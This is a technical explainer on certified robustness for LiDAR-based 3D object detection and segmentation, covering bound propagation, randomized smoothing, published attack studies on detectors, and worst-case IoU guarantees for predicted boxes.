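# Certified robustness for LiDAR object detection and segmentation

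## LiDAR scans, detectors and robustness certificates

Certified robustness is the study of proofs that limit how far a machine learning model's output can change when its input changes. A robustness certificate is a proof that the output for one input keeps a stated property under every alteration in a stated set. LiDAR is the laser sensor that many self-driving vehicles use to measure their surroundings in three dimensions. A certificate for a LiDAR model might guarantee that the model still detects the car ahead when every measured point moves by up to a centimetre. Researchers first built certificates for models that label a single image, and later for models that label a single 3D object. A road scene holds dozens of objects, which a model must find before it can label them.

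### The LiDAR scan

A LiDAR (light detection and ranging) sensor sends out infrared laser pulses at many angles and detects their echoes. Each echo yields one point with x, y and z coordinates and often an intensity, the strength of the returning pulse. One full sweep produces a scan, which is a point cloud, an unordered set of 3D points. In the common spinning design, a stack of lasers, or beams, points at fixed vertical angles while the unit turns 10 or 20 times a second.

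LiDAR scans are large. Sun, Kretzschmar and colleagues (2019) presented the Waymo Open Dataset in *Scalability in Perception for Autonomous Driving* and compared it with three other public driving datasets. Scans average 34,000 points in nuScenes, 107,000 in Argoverse, 120,000 in KITTI and 177,000 in the Waymo dataset, which combines data from five sensors. The Waymo annotators drew about 12 million boxes in 230,000 scans, or about 50 objects per scan.

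The points are spread very unevenly because neighbouring beams diverge as they travel, so the number that hit a given surface falls roughly with the square of its distance. The Velodyne HDL-64E, the 64-beam sensor used to record KITTI, records about 2,083 columns per revolution, with about a third of a degree between beams near the horizon, according to *Training a Fast Object Detector for LiDAR Range Images Using Labeled Data* (2019). By these figures, the rear of a car 1.6 m wide and 1.5 m high returns some 340 points at 20 m, in about 26 columns and 13 rows. At 60 m it returns fewer than 40, in about 9 columns and 4 rows.

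At that density, an object's shape starts to become unclear. *MR-LiDAR* (Cui, Cao and colleagues, 2026) recorded the same vehicles and bicycles with four roadside sensors of 16 to 128 beams. A target with fewer than 40 points generally looked like a sparse moving cluster, and a single scan no longer fixed its extent, position and orientation reliably. The paper presents this threshold as a working rule for annotation, and it may not carry over exactly to a sensor on a car roof. Similarly, *Faraway-Frustum* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2020) remarks that beyond 60 m even people cannot tell object shapes apart in a LiDAR point cloud. By contrast, *nuScenes* (Caesar, Bankiti and colleagues, 2019) reports up to 12,000 points on an object 3 m away.

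Detection accuracy falls as the point count falls. For a baseline detector, Sun and colleagues measured an average precision (a score out of 100 that accounts for missed objects and false alarms) of 82.3 for vehicles within 30 m and 35.7 beyond 50 m. These figures exclude the hardest cases, because the researchers put objects with five points or fewer into a separate difficulty level and ignored objects with no points.

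Occlusion is the other cause of missing data. LiDAR needs a direct line of sight, so one vehicle can hide another, and every object hides its own far side. *A Survey on Adversarial Robustness of LiDAR-based Machine Learning Perception* (Kim and Kaur, 2024) adds that absorbing or transparent materials may return no signal, leaving the same gap in the data as empty space. When Cui and colleagues drove a car behind a parked one, the moving car was completely missing from some scans, and they used drone video to help place its bounding box.

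### From scan to boxes

A 3D object detector turns a scan into a list of boxes. Seven numbers describe each box: three for the centre, three for length, width and height, and one for the heading. The detector also gives each box a class, such as car or pedestrian, and a confidence score.

*PointPillars* (Lang, Vora and colleagues, 2018) presents a detector designed for speed that shows the usual stages in a simple form. The first stage lays a grid of cells 0.16 m on a side over the ground plane and sorts every point into the vertical column, or pillar, above its cell. Other detectors also cut the columns into stacked boxes called voxels. For cars, the grid reaches 70.4 m ahead and 40 m to either side, which makes 220,000 cells. A KITTI scan puts points in only 6,000 to 9,000 of them, leaving about 97% empty. The detector keeps at most 100 points per pillar and drops points at random from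 fuller ones.

The point encoder then describes each point by nine numbers: its coordinates, its reflectance, and its offsets from the average of the points in the pillar and from the pillar's centre. A small network converts these numbers into 64 features, and the encoder keeps the largest value of each feature among the pillar's points. Taking the maximum makes the result independent of the order of the points, an idea that comes from PointNet, an early and influential network for point clouds.

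The detector writes each pillar's 64 features back to the pillar's place on the grid, which produces a kind of image seen from above, with 64 channels instead of a photograph's three. Ordinary 2D convolutions, which combine each cell with its neighbours, process this image at three resolutions. The receptive field, which is the part of the scan that can influence one of a layer's values, is larger for layers further from the input.

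A box head then uses the combined features to predict a score and seven corrections for each template box, called an anchor, at each location of its output map. The anchors have two orientations. For cars, this produces about 110,000 candidate boxes per scan. Nearly all score low, but a real car usually has several overlapping candidates. The last stage, non-maximum suppression (NMS), keeps the highest-scoring box and deletes others that overlap it too much. PointPillars sets the limit at an intersection over union (IoU) of 0.5, where IoU is the area or volume two boxes share divided by the total they cover together. The detector processes 62 scans a second.

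More recent detectors replace individual stages but keep the general order. Voxel-based designs now dominate for large driving scenes, according to *RayMamba* (2026). Many use sparse convolutions, which save computation by skipping empty voxels (*Horizon3D*, 2026). *AevaScenes* (2026), a benchmark for long-range sensing, uses four such detectors as baselines. CenterPoint drops the anchors and predicts a map whose peaks mark object centres. VoxelNeXt predicts boxes directly from occupied voxels. DSVT and TransFusion use attention, which lets features from different places exchange information. DSVT applies it within local groups of voxels, and TransFusion applies it between each candidate object and the map of the scene.

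### From scan to point labels

A semantic segmentation model, or segmenter, assigns a class to every point. *Scalable Certified Segmentation via Randomized Smoothing* (Fischer, Baader and Vechev, 2021) describes it as a function from N components to N labels. For a KITTI scan, that means 120,000 labels on average. The classes depend on the dataset. *Multi-Space Alignments Towards Universal LiDAR Segmentation* (2024) lists 19 for SemanticKITTI and 22 for Waymo's segmentation data.

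For example, PointNet++, the successor of PointNet, selects a subset of the points and groups each with its neighbours to form overlapping regions. An encoder summarizes each region, and repeating the process over larger regions adds wider context. The network then interpolates the summaries back to all the original points, and a final layer assigns a label to each. This kind of segmenter has no boxes to decode and needs no NMS, but it can give neighbouring points different labels, and its output does not group points into objects.

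### What a certificate proves

A simple example of a robustness certificate uses a model whose only input is the measured height of an object. The model outputs "vehicle" above 1.00 m and "other" below. A reading of 1.30 m is 0.30 m from the decision boundary, so no error smaller than 0.30 m can change the label. This subtraction is a certificate that covers infinitely many readings without testing any of them. Its specification consists of a perturbation set and a property of the output. In this example, the perturbation set could be all errors of up to 0.20 m, and the property is that the label remains "vehicle".

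Suppose the model wrongly outputs "other" for heights between 1.4137 m and 1.4138 m. An engineer who tests every centimetre from 1.10 m to 1.50 m will find no failure. But no valid proof of robustness to errors of up to 0.20 m can exist, because the model is not robust to them. A certified model has such a proof, whereas a model that has only withstood the known attacks may still have a defect like this one. An adversarial attack is a deliberate search for a small change that makes a model fail. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) point out in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* that a failed search shows only that this particular attack found nothing. Many defences that relied on such evidence were later broken by stronger attacks, first for images and then for point clouds, as Lorenz, Ruoss and colleagues (2021) note in *Robustness Certification for Point Cloud Models*.

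A certification method must be sound, meaning that it never certifies a property that some allowed perturbation can violate. A complete method would also certify every property that holds, but this usually requires too much computation. Cohen and colleagues observed in 2019 that no complete method had scaled beyond networks with about 100,000 activations (internal values). The bird's-eye image in PointPillars alone has about 14 million entries, though most are zero. Practical methods therefore sometimes fail to certify a robust input.

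A sound certificate guarantees only that a model's output is stable under a specified set of perturbations, and that output can still be wrong. Researchers therefore report certified accuracy, the share of test cases that are both correct and covered by a certificate. On ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs, one classifier from Cohen and colleagues labelled 67% of test images correctly and reached a certified accuracy of 49% for small perturbations. A certificate also doesn't cover perturbations outside the specified set. The LiDAR used for nuScenes has a stated accuracy of ±2 cm, so a proof for points displaced by up to 1 cm would not cover even the sensor's ordinary measurement error.

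### Bound propagation

Methods for producing certificates fall into two broad families. One, bound propagation, is deterministic and works on the network's arithmetic. As Lorenz and colleagues describe it, the method encloses all perturbed inputs in a simple shape, pushes that shape through the network layer by layer, and checks that every output in the resulting shape has the required property.

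The simplest shape is an interval for each number. For example, a neuron might compute 2a − 3b − 0.2 and then apply ReLU, which replaces negative values with zero. If a is 1.0 and b is 0.5, each uncertain by 0.1, the sum ranges from −0.2 (when a is 0.9 and b is 0.6) to 0.8 (when a is 1.1 and b is 0.4). After ReLU, the output must lie between 0 and 0.8. The next layer takes that interval as its input, and the process repeats through to the final scores.

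These limits are exact for one neuron but widen over several layers, because plain interval arithmetic does not track which values depend on the same input. Suppose two neurons both output a value x between 0.9 and 1.1, and a later neuron subtracts one from the other and adds 0.1. The true result is always 0.1, but interval arithmetic treats the two copies as independent and returns the range from −0.1 to 0.3. This range is sound because it contains the true value, but it is too loose to certify that the result stays positive. Much of the research in this family is about finding tighter bounds that are still practical to compute for large networks, such as linear upper and lower bounds that retain the connection to the input.

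### Randomized smoothing

The other family starts from repeated runs of the model. Randomized smoothing takes any base classifier, adds random Gaussian noise to the input many times, and outputs the label that the base classifier returns most often. Cohen and colleagues proved how stable this vote is. If the noise has standard deviation σ and the winning label has probability at least p, with p above one half, then the vote stays the same for every perturbation of length less than

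R = σ Φ⁻¹(p),

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. Length here means Euclidean length: the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all coordinates.

With a reading of 1.30 m and noise of σ = 0.20 m, the height classifier's noisy reading stays above 1.00 m with probability 0.933. Since Φ⁻¹(0.933) is 1.5, the certified radius R is 0.20 × 1.5 = 0.30 m, exactly the distance to the boundary. Cohen and colleagues show that, among all base classifiers that return the winning label with probability p, the least stable has a single flat boundary at right angles to the perturbation. A shift of length d lowers the probability of the winning label to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − d/σ) at worst, which stays above one half as long as d is less than R. The bound is tight for the height classifier because its boundary has this form.

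On a full scan, the same radius has to cover many coordinates. For a model that gives one label to a whole scan, with σ = 5 cm and p = 0.99, the radius is 11.6 cm. An attacker may move a single point by that full distance. If the perturbation is spread equally over the 120,000 points of an average KITTI scan, each point can move by about a third of a millimetre.

Nobody can compute p exactly for a large network, so the method estimates it by sampling. Cohen and colleagues used 100 noisy copies to guess the winning label and another 100,000 to find a lower limit for its probability, with at most a 0.1% chance that a certificate they issued was false. If the lower limit does not exceed one half, the method abstains. The sample size also limits the certified radius to about 3.8σ, even when all 100,000 copies agree. Certifying one ImageNet photograph took 110 seconds. Prediction without a certificate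 took 0.15 seconds using 100 copies, but with so few copies the classifier abstained on 12% of the images. Because box coordinates are numbers rather than labels, certifying them requires a variant called median smoothing, which bounds a percentile of the outputs.

Bound propagation gives a deterministic proof about the network itself, so the vehicle can run that network unchanged. Smoothing gives a high-confidence statement about a smoothed version of the model, which applies only if the vehicle runs that version, with its many noisy copies of every scan. Smoothing requires no knowledge of the base model's internals, whereas bound propagation needs a valid rule for every operation between the points and the output. In a detector like PointPillars, those operations include sorting points into pillars and deleting overlapping boxes.

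## Why most certificates cover a single object

Researchers have mostly applied bound propagation, smoothing and related voting methods to classifiers, which take the points of one object and return one label. The usual test set is ModelNet40, a collection of 12,311 synthetic 3D models in 40 categories. Researchers sample points from the whole surface of each model, including sides that would be hidden from a real sensor. Each point cloud contains one object and no background.

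### Six certification methods

*PointGuard* (Liu, Jia and Gong, 2021) certified classifiers against an attacker who may add, delete or arbitrarily modify a limited number of points. With 30 of 2,048 points modified, its certified accuracy on ModelNet40 was 69.7%, while an attack reduced an undefended PointNet to 0%. PointGuard's guarantee has a small chance of being wrong. *PointCert* (Zhang, Jia and colleagues, 2023) removed that chance and certified 79% of objects against 50 perturbed points out of 10,000. Both methods take a vote among predictions on small subsets of the points.

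Three other methods certify transformations of a whole object, such as a rotation: Lorenz and colleagues' verifier 3DCertify and the smoothing methods TPC and 3DeformRS. *Certified L2-Norm Robustness of 3D Point Cloud Recognition in the Frequency Domain* (Zhou, Wang and Chen, 2025) presents FreqCert, a more recent method whose certificate limits the total displacement of all points. The table gives point counts for the methods that certify changes to individual points, because a budget of 50 points is hard to interpret without the total.

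| Method | Task | Perturbation set | Points per object | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PointGuard | Classification | A limited number of points added, deleted or modified | 2,048 | Probabilistic |
| PointCert | Classification | A limited number of points added, deleted or modified | Up to 10,000 | Deterministic |
| 3DCertify | Classification, part segmentation | Transformations such as rotation | – | Deterministic |
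| TPC | Classification | Transformations such as rotation | – | Probabilistic |
| 3DeformRS | Classification | Transformations such as rotation | – | Probabilistic |
| FreqCert | Classification | Limited total displacement of all points | 1,024 or 2,048 | Deterministic, as claimed |

Part segmentation labels the points of one isolated object, for example as the wing or tail of an aeroplane, so it does not involve a scene either. The real scans in these studies also show single objects. Liu and colleagues extracted 8,324 objects from ScanNet, a set of indoor recordings. ScanObjectNN contains 2,902 scanned objects in 15 categories. COMMIT, which certifies the detection of a rotated or shifted vehicle, is an exception.

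### The frequency-domain certificate

FreqCert turns the object into a graph by linking each point to its nearest neighbours. The graph has a set of basic patterns, like the tones that make up a sound, and some vary more slowly across the object than others. The method keeps the 128 slowest patterns and finds, for each point, the pattern in which it responds most strongly. It then divides the patterns into 32 overlapping bands, draws 128 points for each band, classifies each group of points separately and takes a majority vote.

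Zhou and colleagues report some certified accuracy on ModelNet40 for total displacements of up to 0.12, in the units of the rescaled object. Their randomized smoothing baseline certified nothing beyond 0.02. But their proof for FreqCert does not support the 0.12 figure. They argue that a small displacement leaves every point in the same band, and conclude that no group changes its label. The points in each group have still moved, though, and the proof places no condition on how the classifier responds. A group close to a decision boundary can change its label after an arbitrarily small movement, and all 32 votes could change together.

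The algebra has errors too. One step uses the inequality 2x + x² < x/2 for small positive x, which is false because 2x alone is larger than x/2. In another step, the square root of the number of patterns moves from the denominator to the numerator. With 128 patterns, this makes the certified radius 64 times larger than the proof's limits for individual points allow. Without a corrected proof, the 0.12 is not a sound certificate.

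### One label or a list of boxes

A classifier chooses from a fixed list of labels, so a certificate only has to show that the top label keeps a positive margin over every other label. Bound propagation compares the top label's lowest possible score with the highest possible score of each other label. A voting method compares the top label's lead with the number of votes an attacker could change.

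A detector has no fixed list of possible outputs, because the number of objects is unknown in advance and a perturbation can remove a box, create one, or merge two into one. Box coordinates are continuous and usually shift a little whenever the points do, so a certificate has to state how much movement is acceptable. The detector must also avoid reporting objects that do not exist in the background, such as road, walls and vegetation, which makes up most of the scan.

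One way to reuse the existing certificates would be to run an ordinary detector and pass the points in each box to a certified classifier. This would certify the label the classifier gives those points, but not the detector's choice of boxes. If a perturbation makes the detector miss a pedestrian, the classifier never receives the pedestrian's points.

Certifying each object separately would also multiply the computation and the chance of error. With about 50 objects per scan and 10 scans a second, a vehicle would need 500 certificates a second. Zhang and colleagues argue that probabilistic guarantees are not good enough for systems that classify point clouds frequently, and give an error probability of 0.001 as an example. With that error probability, the vehicle could issue an average of one false certificate every two seconds. PointCert avoids this problem but takes up to about half a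 second per object, or up to about 25 seconds for 50 objects processed one after another.

The benchmarks also differ from road scans in size. A KITTI scan has 12 times as many points as the largest objects in the table and over 100 times as many as the smallest. But individual objects on the road can have far fewer points than the benchmark objects. Thirty modified points are 1.5% of a ModelNet40 object with 2,048 points, but at least three quarters of the points on the rear of a car 60 m away. An attacker with PointCert's budget of 50 points could delete every point on that car, so no method could certify its detection.

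### What rescaling hides

Researchers usually move the centre of each benchmark object to the origin and divide all its coordinates by the distance to the farthest point, so that every object fits inside a sphere of radius 1. This makes training easier because the classifier does not have to learn to recognise a chair at different sizes and positions. It also removes the position and size that a detector has to predict, and a perturbation of a given size in these coordinates corresponds to different physical lengths for different objects.

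A car 4.5 m long, 1.8 m wide and 1.5 m high has a diagonal of 5.07 m, so it fits in a sphere of radius 2.54 m. When that sphere is scaled to radius 1, a perturbation of 0.01 corresponds to 2.5 cm on the car. The same perturbation is about 1 cm for a pedestrian 1.7 m tall and about 6 cm for a 12 m bus. If the sensor sees only the rear of the car, the visible points fit in a smaller sphere and 0.01 corresponds to 1.2 cm. If a full scan were scaled so that the far corner of the PointPillars grid was at distance 1, 0.01 would correspond to 81 cm.

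The same conversion applies to FreqCert's reported radius, a total displacement of 0.12. Spread equally over 1,024 points, this displacement moves each point of the car by just under 1 cm, less than half the 2 cm sensor error stated for nuScenes.

Rescaling is sensitive to the input because the farthest point sets the scale. A single false echo 10 m from the centre of the car would shrink the car's other points to about a quarter of their normal rescaled size. A proof about the classifier alone applies only after rescaling, so it does not cover this change.

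The choice of coordinates also affects comparisons between methods. To compare smoothing with PointGuard, Liu and colleagues converted smoothing's radius into a number of arbitrarily modified points. They took the largest possible distance between two ModelNet40 points to be 2√3, or about 3.46, so smoothing needs a radius of at least 3.46 to cover one modified point. With their noise standard deviation of 0.5, smoothing could certify a radius of at most about 1.9, even with 100,000 noisy copies. Its certified accuracy of 0% against 30 modified points therefore follows from the conversion and is not evidence that smoothing performs badly against small shifts of many points.

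### How detectors respond to small changes

A sound method never certifies a prediction that an attack can break, so a model's accuracy under attack is an upper limit on its certified accuracy for any perturbation set that includes the attack. For classifiers, accuracy under attack and certified accuracy can be close. DUP-Net, a defence without proofs, still classified 67.7% of ModelNet40 objects correctly after an attack deleted 100 points from each, and Liu and colleagues certified 64.3% accuracy for PointGuard against any deletion of that size. These are different models, so the two figures are not upper and lower limits on the robustness of either one.

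Attacks and noise tests have produced far more evidence about detectors than proofs have. In *Evaluating the Robustness of LiDAR-based 3D Obstacles Detection*, Pham, Yang and Yang (2024) tested five detectors against random errors of the size that a working sensor produces. Their framework, SORBET, shifted points in 3,769 KITTI scans by at most 2 cm. When the shifts could affect any part of the scan, the number of detected obstacles changed by up to 17.5% for PointRCNN, 9.6% for PointPillars, 6.8% for the detector in Baidu's Apollo driving system, 6.4% for Voxel R-CNN and 3.1% for TED. Voxel R-CNN and TED detect only cars, which are larger and easier to find than pedestrians.

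Some of these changes may be small movements across a threshold. Pham and colleagues counted a car as detected if the predicted box had an IoU of at least 0.7 with the labelled one. The average IoU before any perturbation was only between 0.7 and 0.8, so a slight shift of the box could turn a detection into a miss. Other changes were larger. For PointRCNN, the boxes of 19% of obstacles moved by more than 10 cm along at least one axis, over five times the largest shift of any point. For TED, uniform noise across the scan changed no detections, but Gaussian noise with the same 2 cm limit changed 394. An exact zero over thousands of cars is surprising and may reflect how the researchers applied the noise.

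Arzberger and Tavakoli Kolagari (2025), in *Hi-ALPS*, compared six detectors on KITTI under five levels of increasingly targeted perturbation. They changed a quarter or half of the points in each detected object:

- Level 1 shifts random points in random directions by up to 1% of the box's diagonal, or about 5 cm for a car.
- Level 2 slides random points towards the centre of the box.
- Level 3 does the same to the outermost points, which define the object's outline.
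- Level 4 adds or deletes random points.
- Level 5 adds or deletes points at the outline.

Level 1 had no significant effect on any detector. With half the points changed, mean average precision fell to around 75% of its normal value at level 2 and to less than half at level 5. These higher levels are not small perturbations, since a point can move all the way to the centre of the object.

The level 1 result seems to conflict with SORBET, because both studies tested PointPillars and PointRCNN on KITTI and SORBET used smaller shifts. One difference is that Arzberger and Tavakoli Kolagari changed only points inside the boxes. When Pham and colleagues limited Gaussian noise to labelled objects, the change in PointPillars' detections fell from 6.1% to 2.9%. The surroundings also affected the Hi-ALPS results at level 3, where extending the perturbation to an area around each box lowered precision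 for all six detectors, though this also made more points available to change. The studies also used different measures. Mean average precision summarizes a whole dataset, so a car gained in one scan can offset a car lost in another, but a certificate applies to a particular scan and has to count the car lost there.

Deliberate attacks do more damage. In *Comprehensive Robustness Analysis of LiDAR-based 3D Object Detection in Autonomous Driving* (July 2026), Chandorkar, Krink and colleagues tested four detectors on nuScenes and Waymo. Four of their five attacks use knowledge of the network's internals. Three of these shift, add or delete points to lower the detector's confidence, and the fourth targets its intermediate features. The table shows the drop in average precision for cars on nuScenes, relative to its value without an attack.

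| Detector | Cell type | Points shifted | Points added | Points deleted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CenterPoint | Voxel | 65.5% | 3.9% | 15.1% |
| FocalFormer3D | Voxel | 38.9% | 7.8% | 20.6% |
| PillarNeSt | Pillar | 20.2% | 32.2% | 24.6% |
| PointPillars | Pillar | 10.0% | 85.4% | 25.9% |

No detector did well against every attack. PointPillars lost the least when points shifted and by far the most when the attacker added points, so a certificate against shifts would be little evidence of its overall robustness. This pattern is partly by design, because Chandorkar and colleagues chose the attacks so that at least one would suit each detector's weaknesses. Still, the shift attack produced a similar split on Waymo, where average precision for cars fell by 91.0% for CenterPoint and 88.5% for FocalFormer3D, but by only 18.6% for PillarNeSt and 9.4% for PointPillars.

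Shifting points harmed detection of pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists more than detection of cars. On nuScenes, the shift attack reduced CenterPoint's average precision for this group by 85.8% and FocalFormer3D's by 81.5%. The attacks mostly made the detectors miss real objects rather than report false ones. Objects close to the vehicle were not reliably safer from the shift attack, even though they have many more points. The researchers suggest that attention in FocalFormer3D lets disturbances in distant parts of the scan affect a real object's features, but they did not test this explanation separately.

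The fifth attack, which does not use the network's internals, typically caused losses below 2.6%. Chandorkar and colleagues interpret this as robustness to such attacks, but the attack may simply have been weak, since the four stronger ones found perturbations that defeated the same detectors.

These results limit what anyone could certify for the tested networks without changing them. Training for robustness would produce a different network with different limits. Smoothing would also change the limits, since an attack that defeats a single run may fail against the combined output of many runs.

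## What a certified 3D detector must guarantee

Before anyone can prove that a detector's list of boxes is robust, they have to define which changes to the list are acceptable. Published certificates define this in different ways, so two detectors with the same certified accuracy may offer quite different protection.

### Five properties of the output

Suppose that P is a scan and D(P′) is the list of boxes the detector reports for an altered scan P′. Each entry consists of a box b = (x, y, z, w, h, l, r), a class c and a confidence score s. The box parameters are the centre, the width, height and length, and the yaw r, which is the heading angle. The detector reports a box only if its score reaches a threshold η. For a real object with box b* and class c*, a certificate could guarantee any of these properties for every P′ in the perturbation set:

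- Presence: D(P′) contains a box for the object, with s ≥ η.
- Position: that box stays close enough to the object, for example IoU(b, b*) ≥ t for some limit t.
- Class: that box has c = c*.
- No false boxes: every box in D(P′) belongs to a real object.
- Count: D(P′) contains at most N boxes.

Guarantees of an object's presence, position and class are of little use unless the same box satisfies all three. In *COMMIT*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2024) certify presence and position separately for a vehicle driving ahead. For one LiDAR detector and rotations of up to 20°, they certified the position in every test scene but a detection score of 0.8 in none. The detection score is the highest score of any box with the vehicle's label, so presence would still hold if the detector missed the vehicle ahead but confidently reported another vehicle elsewhere in the scan.

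Proving that a detector outputs no false boxes is harder than proving that it keeps a true one, because the proof has to cover every candidate box. Each of the roughly 110,000 candidates in PointPillars would have to stay below the score threshold, be suppressed by a higher-scoring neighbour, or match a real object.

Limiting the number of boxes a detector can produce is a weaker guarantee than ruling out false boxes. *Detection as Regression* (Chiang, Curry et al., 2020) uses such a limit to define certified precision as the number of certifiably correct boxes divided by the largest number of boxes that any allowed perturbation could produce. Certified recall divides by the number of real objects instead. If 40 of 50 objects have certified boxes and no perturbation can produce more than 60 boxes, certified recall is 80% and certified precision is 67%. At most 20 boxes are false, but one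 of them could be directly in front of the vehicle.

The limit has to include every place in the output that could hold a box under some perturbation. Chiang and colleagues describe counting the places that are "certifiably non-empty". Taken literally, this leaves out places that hold a box only under some perturbations, so it would overstate the precision.

### Which box is the same object

Presence, position and class all refer to the box "for the object", but a detector does not link its boxes to objects. A perturbation can change the order of the boxes, or make a different candidate survive non-maximum suppression.

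If the certificate compares boxes with labelled objects, a strict IoU limit removes most of the ambiguity in matching them. A box with an IoU above 0.5 has more than half of its own volume inside the object, so it cannot match two objects that do not overlap. The certificate then only has to guarantee that, for every altered scan, some reported box has the right class and an IoU above the limit. That box can come from a different candidate in each scan.

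Many proofs require one particular candidate to remain a detection, because a single output is easier to bound. *ROSAR* (2024), which concerns object detection in sonar images, defines a property that a perturbation violates if the candidate's score falls below the threshold or its class changes. A robust detector can fail this requirement, since a neighbouring candidate may replace the original with almost the same box. The property also doesn't limit how far the box moves. The researchers considered a proof infeasible for most detectors of realistic size, so they tested theirs with attacks instead.

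*The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (2025) describes a more permissive benchmark, in which at least one box must predict the same object with a score above a threshold. The benchmark network is a reduced version of the image detector YOLOv2 and produces 845 candidate boxes for a 52 × 52 pixel image.

Another option is to take the highest-scoring box, as Huang and colleagues do for the vehicle ahead. This works when only one object matters, but on a street with 50 objects, the highest-scoring box gives no information about the other 49.

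Smoothing makes matching harder because it has to combine the boxes from many noisy runs. Chiang and colleagues sort the boxes from each run and treat each place in the sorted list as a separate output, with infinity in the empty places. If one run finds an extra object near the start of the list, every later box moves down a place, and the method combines coordinates from different objects. To limit this mixing, they divide the boxes into bins by class and by location in a 3 × 3 grid, and sort each bin separately. On COCO, a standard collection of everyday photographs, binning and sorting by location raised certified average precision from 1.24% to 4.18% with the same detector, noise and perturbation set.

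### Truth or prediction as the reference

The reference box b* can be the object's labelled position or the detector's own output for the unaltered scan. A certificate against the unaltered output proves only stability, so a detector that consistently places a car two metres too far away could pass. *Correctness Verification of Neural Networks* (2019) points out that, even with labels, standard robustness proofs define the correct answer only for the labelled input at the centre of each region.

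Labels exist only for recorded data, so a vehicle on the road can check stability but not correctness. A developer can combine the two, because the quantity 1 − IoU behaves like a distance and satisfies the triangle inequality:

1 − IoU(b, truth) ≤ (1 − IoU(b, prediction)) + (1 − IoU(prediction, truth)).

If the unaltered prediction has an IoU of 0.8 with the ground truth, and every perturbed box has an IoU of at least 0.8 with that prediction, then every perturbed box has an IoU of at least 0.6 with the ground truth. If the unaltered prediction has an IoU of 0.75 with the ground truth, which is within the range of averages that Pham and colleagues measured, a guarantee of 0.7 against the ground truth would need a certified IoU of 0.95 against the prediction. Certifying directly against the ground truth avoids this drop in guaranteed IoU.

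A labelled box is a valid reference only if the perturbation doesn't move the real object. Sensor noise doesn't move it, but if the perturbation represents a turning vehicle, the reference box has to turn as well.

### Worst-case IoU without rotation

Bound propagation and median smoothing both give lower and upper limits for each box parameter. A position certificate then requires computing the lowest IoU of any box within those limits.

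For an upright rectangle, this calculation is exact and short. Moving an edge further from the matching edge of the true box never raises the IoU, so the lowest IoU occurs when each of the four edges is at one end of its interval. That leaves 2⁴ = 16 rectangles to check. Chiang and colleagues compute the IoU of all 16 and keep the smallest. If the intervals allow the right edge to meet or cross the left one, the box can shrink to nothing and the worst-case IoU is zero. An upright 3D box with a fixed heading has six faces, so the same argument requires checking 2⁶ = 64 boxes.

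Suppose a car is 4.5 m long and 1.8 m wide seen from above, and each edge of its predicted box may be off by up to 20 cm. Of the 16 rectangles with every edge off by the full 20 cm, the one with all edges moved inwards has the lowest IoU with the true box. It measures 4.1 m by 1.4 m, and its IoU of 0.71 is just above the usual KITTI threshold of 0.7 for cars. For a pedestrian with a 60 cm by 60 cm footprint, the same errors can leave a 20 cm by 20 cm box with an IoU of 0.11.

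Plain interval arithmetic gives a much lower value because it divides the smallest possible intersection by the largest possible union. No single box can produce both, since the smallest intersection needs a shrunken box and the largest union needs an enlarged one. For the car above, this method gives 0.44, so the proof would fail even at a limit of 0.5.

Cohen, Ducoffe and colleagues (2024), in *Verification for Object Detection*, measured how much this difference matters in practice. Their method, IBP IoU (later renamed VerifIoU), first uses existing bound-propagation tools to find an interval for each box coordinate, then bounds the IoU with the labelled box. They use the IoU's partial derivatives to determine how it changes with each coordinate, and prove that no sound method can get tighter bounds from the same intervals. For the lower bound, this gives the same set of corner rectangles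 that Chiang and colleagues used.

The main experiment tests runway detection in images from an aircraft's camera. The researchers chose 40 synthetic images of an airport in Reykjavík, viewed from 0.6 to 2 km away and reduced to 256 × 256 pixels. They certified a box if its IoU with the label stayed at 0.5 or above. The table shows the share of boxes certified using coordinate intervals from CROWN, a method that propagates linear bounds.

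| Perturbation | Size | Interval arithmetic | Exact IoU bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent noise on each pixel | 0.0004 | 25.0% | 97.2% |
| Independent noise on each pixel | 0.0006 | 2.8% | 75.0% |
| Independent noise on each pixel | 0.0008 | 0% | 27.8% |
| Brightness of the whole image | 0.004 | 77.8% | 94.4% |
| Brightness of the whole image | 0.008 | 11.1% | 66.7% |

The exact bound took little extra time because nearly all the computation goes into bounding the network. But the bound could not make up for poor coordinate intervals. When the researchers also used plain intervals inside the network, they certified no boxes.

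The certified perturbations are tiny: if pixel values run from 0 to 1, noise of 0.0004 is about a tenth of one brightness step in an 8-bit image. The network is also far simpler than a LiDAR detector, with three convolutional layers and a single output box. The method assumes that the same candidate always scores highest, which is trivially true with one box but would need its own proof in a detector with many candidates. *LipSSD* (2026) describes formal verification of this kind as limited in scope and not yet applicable to large detectors and datasets.

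Certification failed mostly in images taken far from the runway. Cohen, Ducoffe and colleagues blame the network, but the use of IoU as the measure probably contributes too. The runway looks smaller from far away, and the same coordinate error lowers the IoU more when the box is small, as with the pedestrian.

### Worst-case IoU with rotation

Once the yaw can vary too, checking only the ends of each interval is no longer sound. If the yaw could be anything from 0° to 180° and the other parameters are exact, both ends of the interval describe the same rectangle, with an IoU of 1. At 90°, however, the car's box is perpendicular to the true box, and the IoU is 0.25.

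Huang and colleagues use an envelope to guarantee a minimum overlap with the object. For a box of fixed size, they calculate how far each of the four corners of its footprint can move as the centre and yaw vary within their limits. The envelope is the convex hull of these corner regions, the smallest convex shape around them, and it contains every possible footprint. The area of a footprint outside the object therefore can't exceed the area of the envelope outside the object. Subtracting that envelope area from the footprint's area gives a lower bound on the overlap.

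Their Theorem 3.6 turns this overlap into an IoU bound:

IoU ≥ h₁(A₁ − E₁) / (V* + V₂ − h₂(A₂ − E₂)).

Subscript 1 refers to the smallest box size within the limits and subscript 2 to the largest. A is the area of the footprint, E is the area of its envelope outside the object's footprint, and h is the height over which the box is certain to overlap the object. V₂ is the volume of the largest box and V* that of the object. The numerator is a lower bound on the intersection, and the denominator is an upper bound on the union.

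The bound is sound if the parameter limits are, but it can be very loose. For the same car, with the centre and size known exactly and the heading known to within 5°, the worst actual IoU is 0.89, but the theorem guarantees only 0.60. With the heading known to within 10°, these figures fall to 0.80 and 0.34. The envelope includes the areas that the box sweeps when it turns left and when it turns right, although no single box can occupy both. Splitting the yaw interval into narrow slices, applying the theorem to each and keeping the lowest result would remove most of this looseness without running the detector again, since only the geometry changes.

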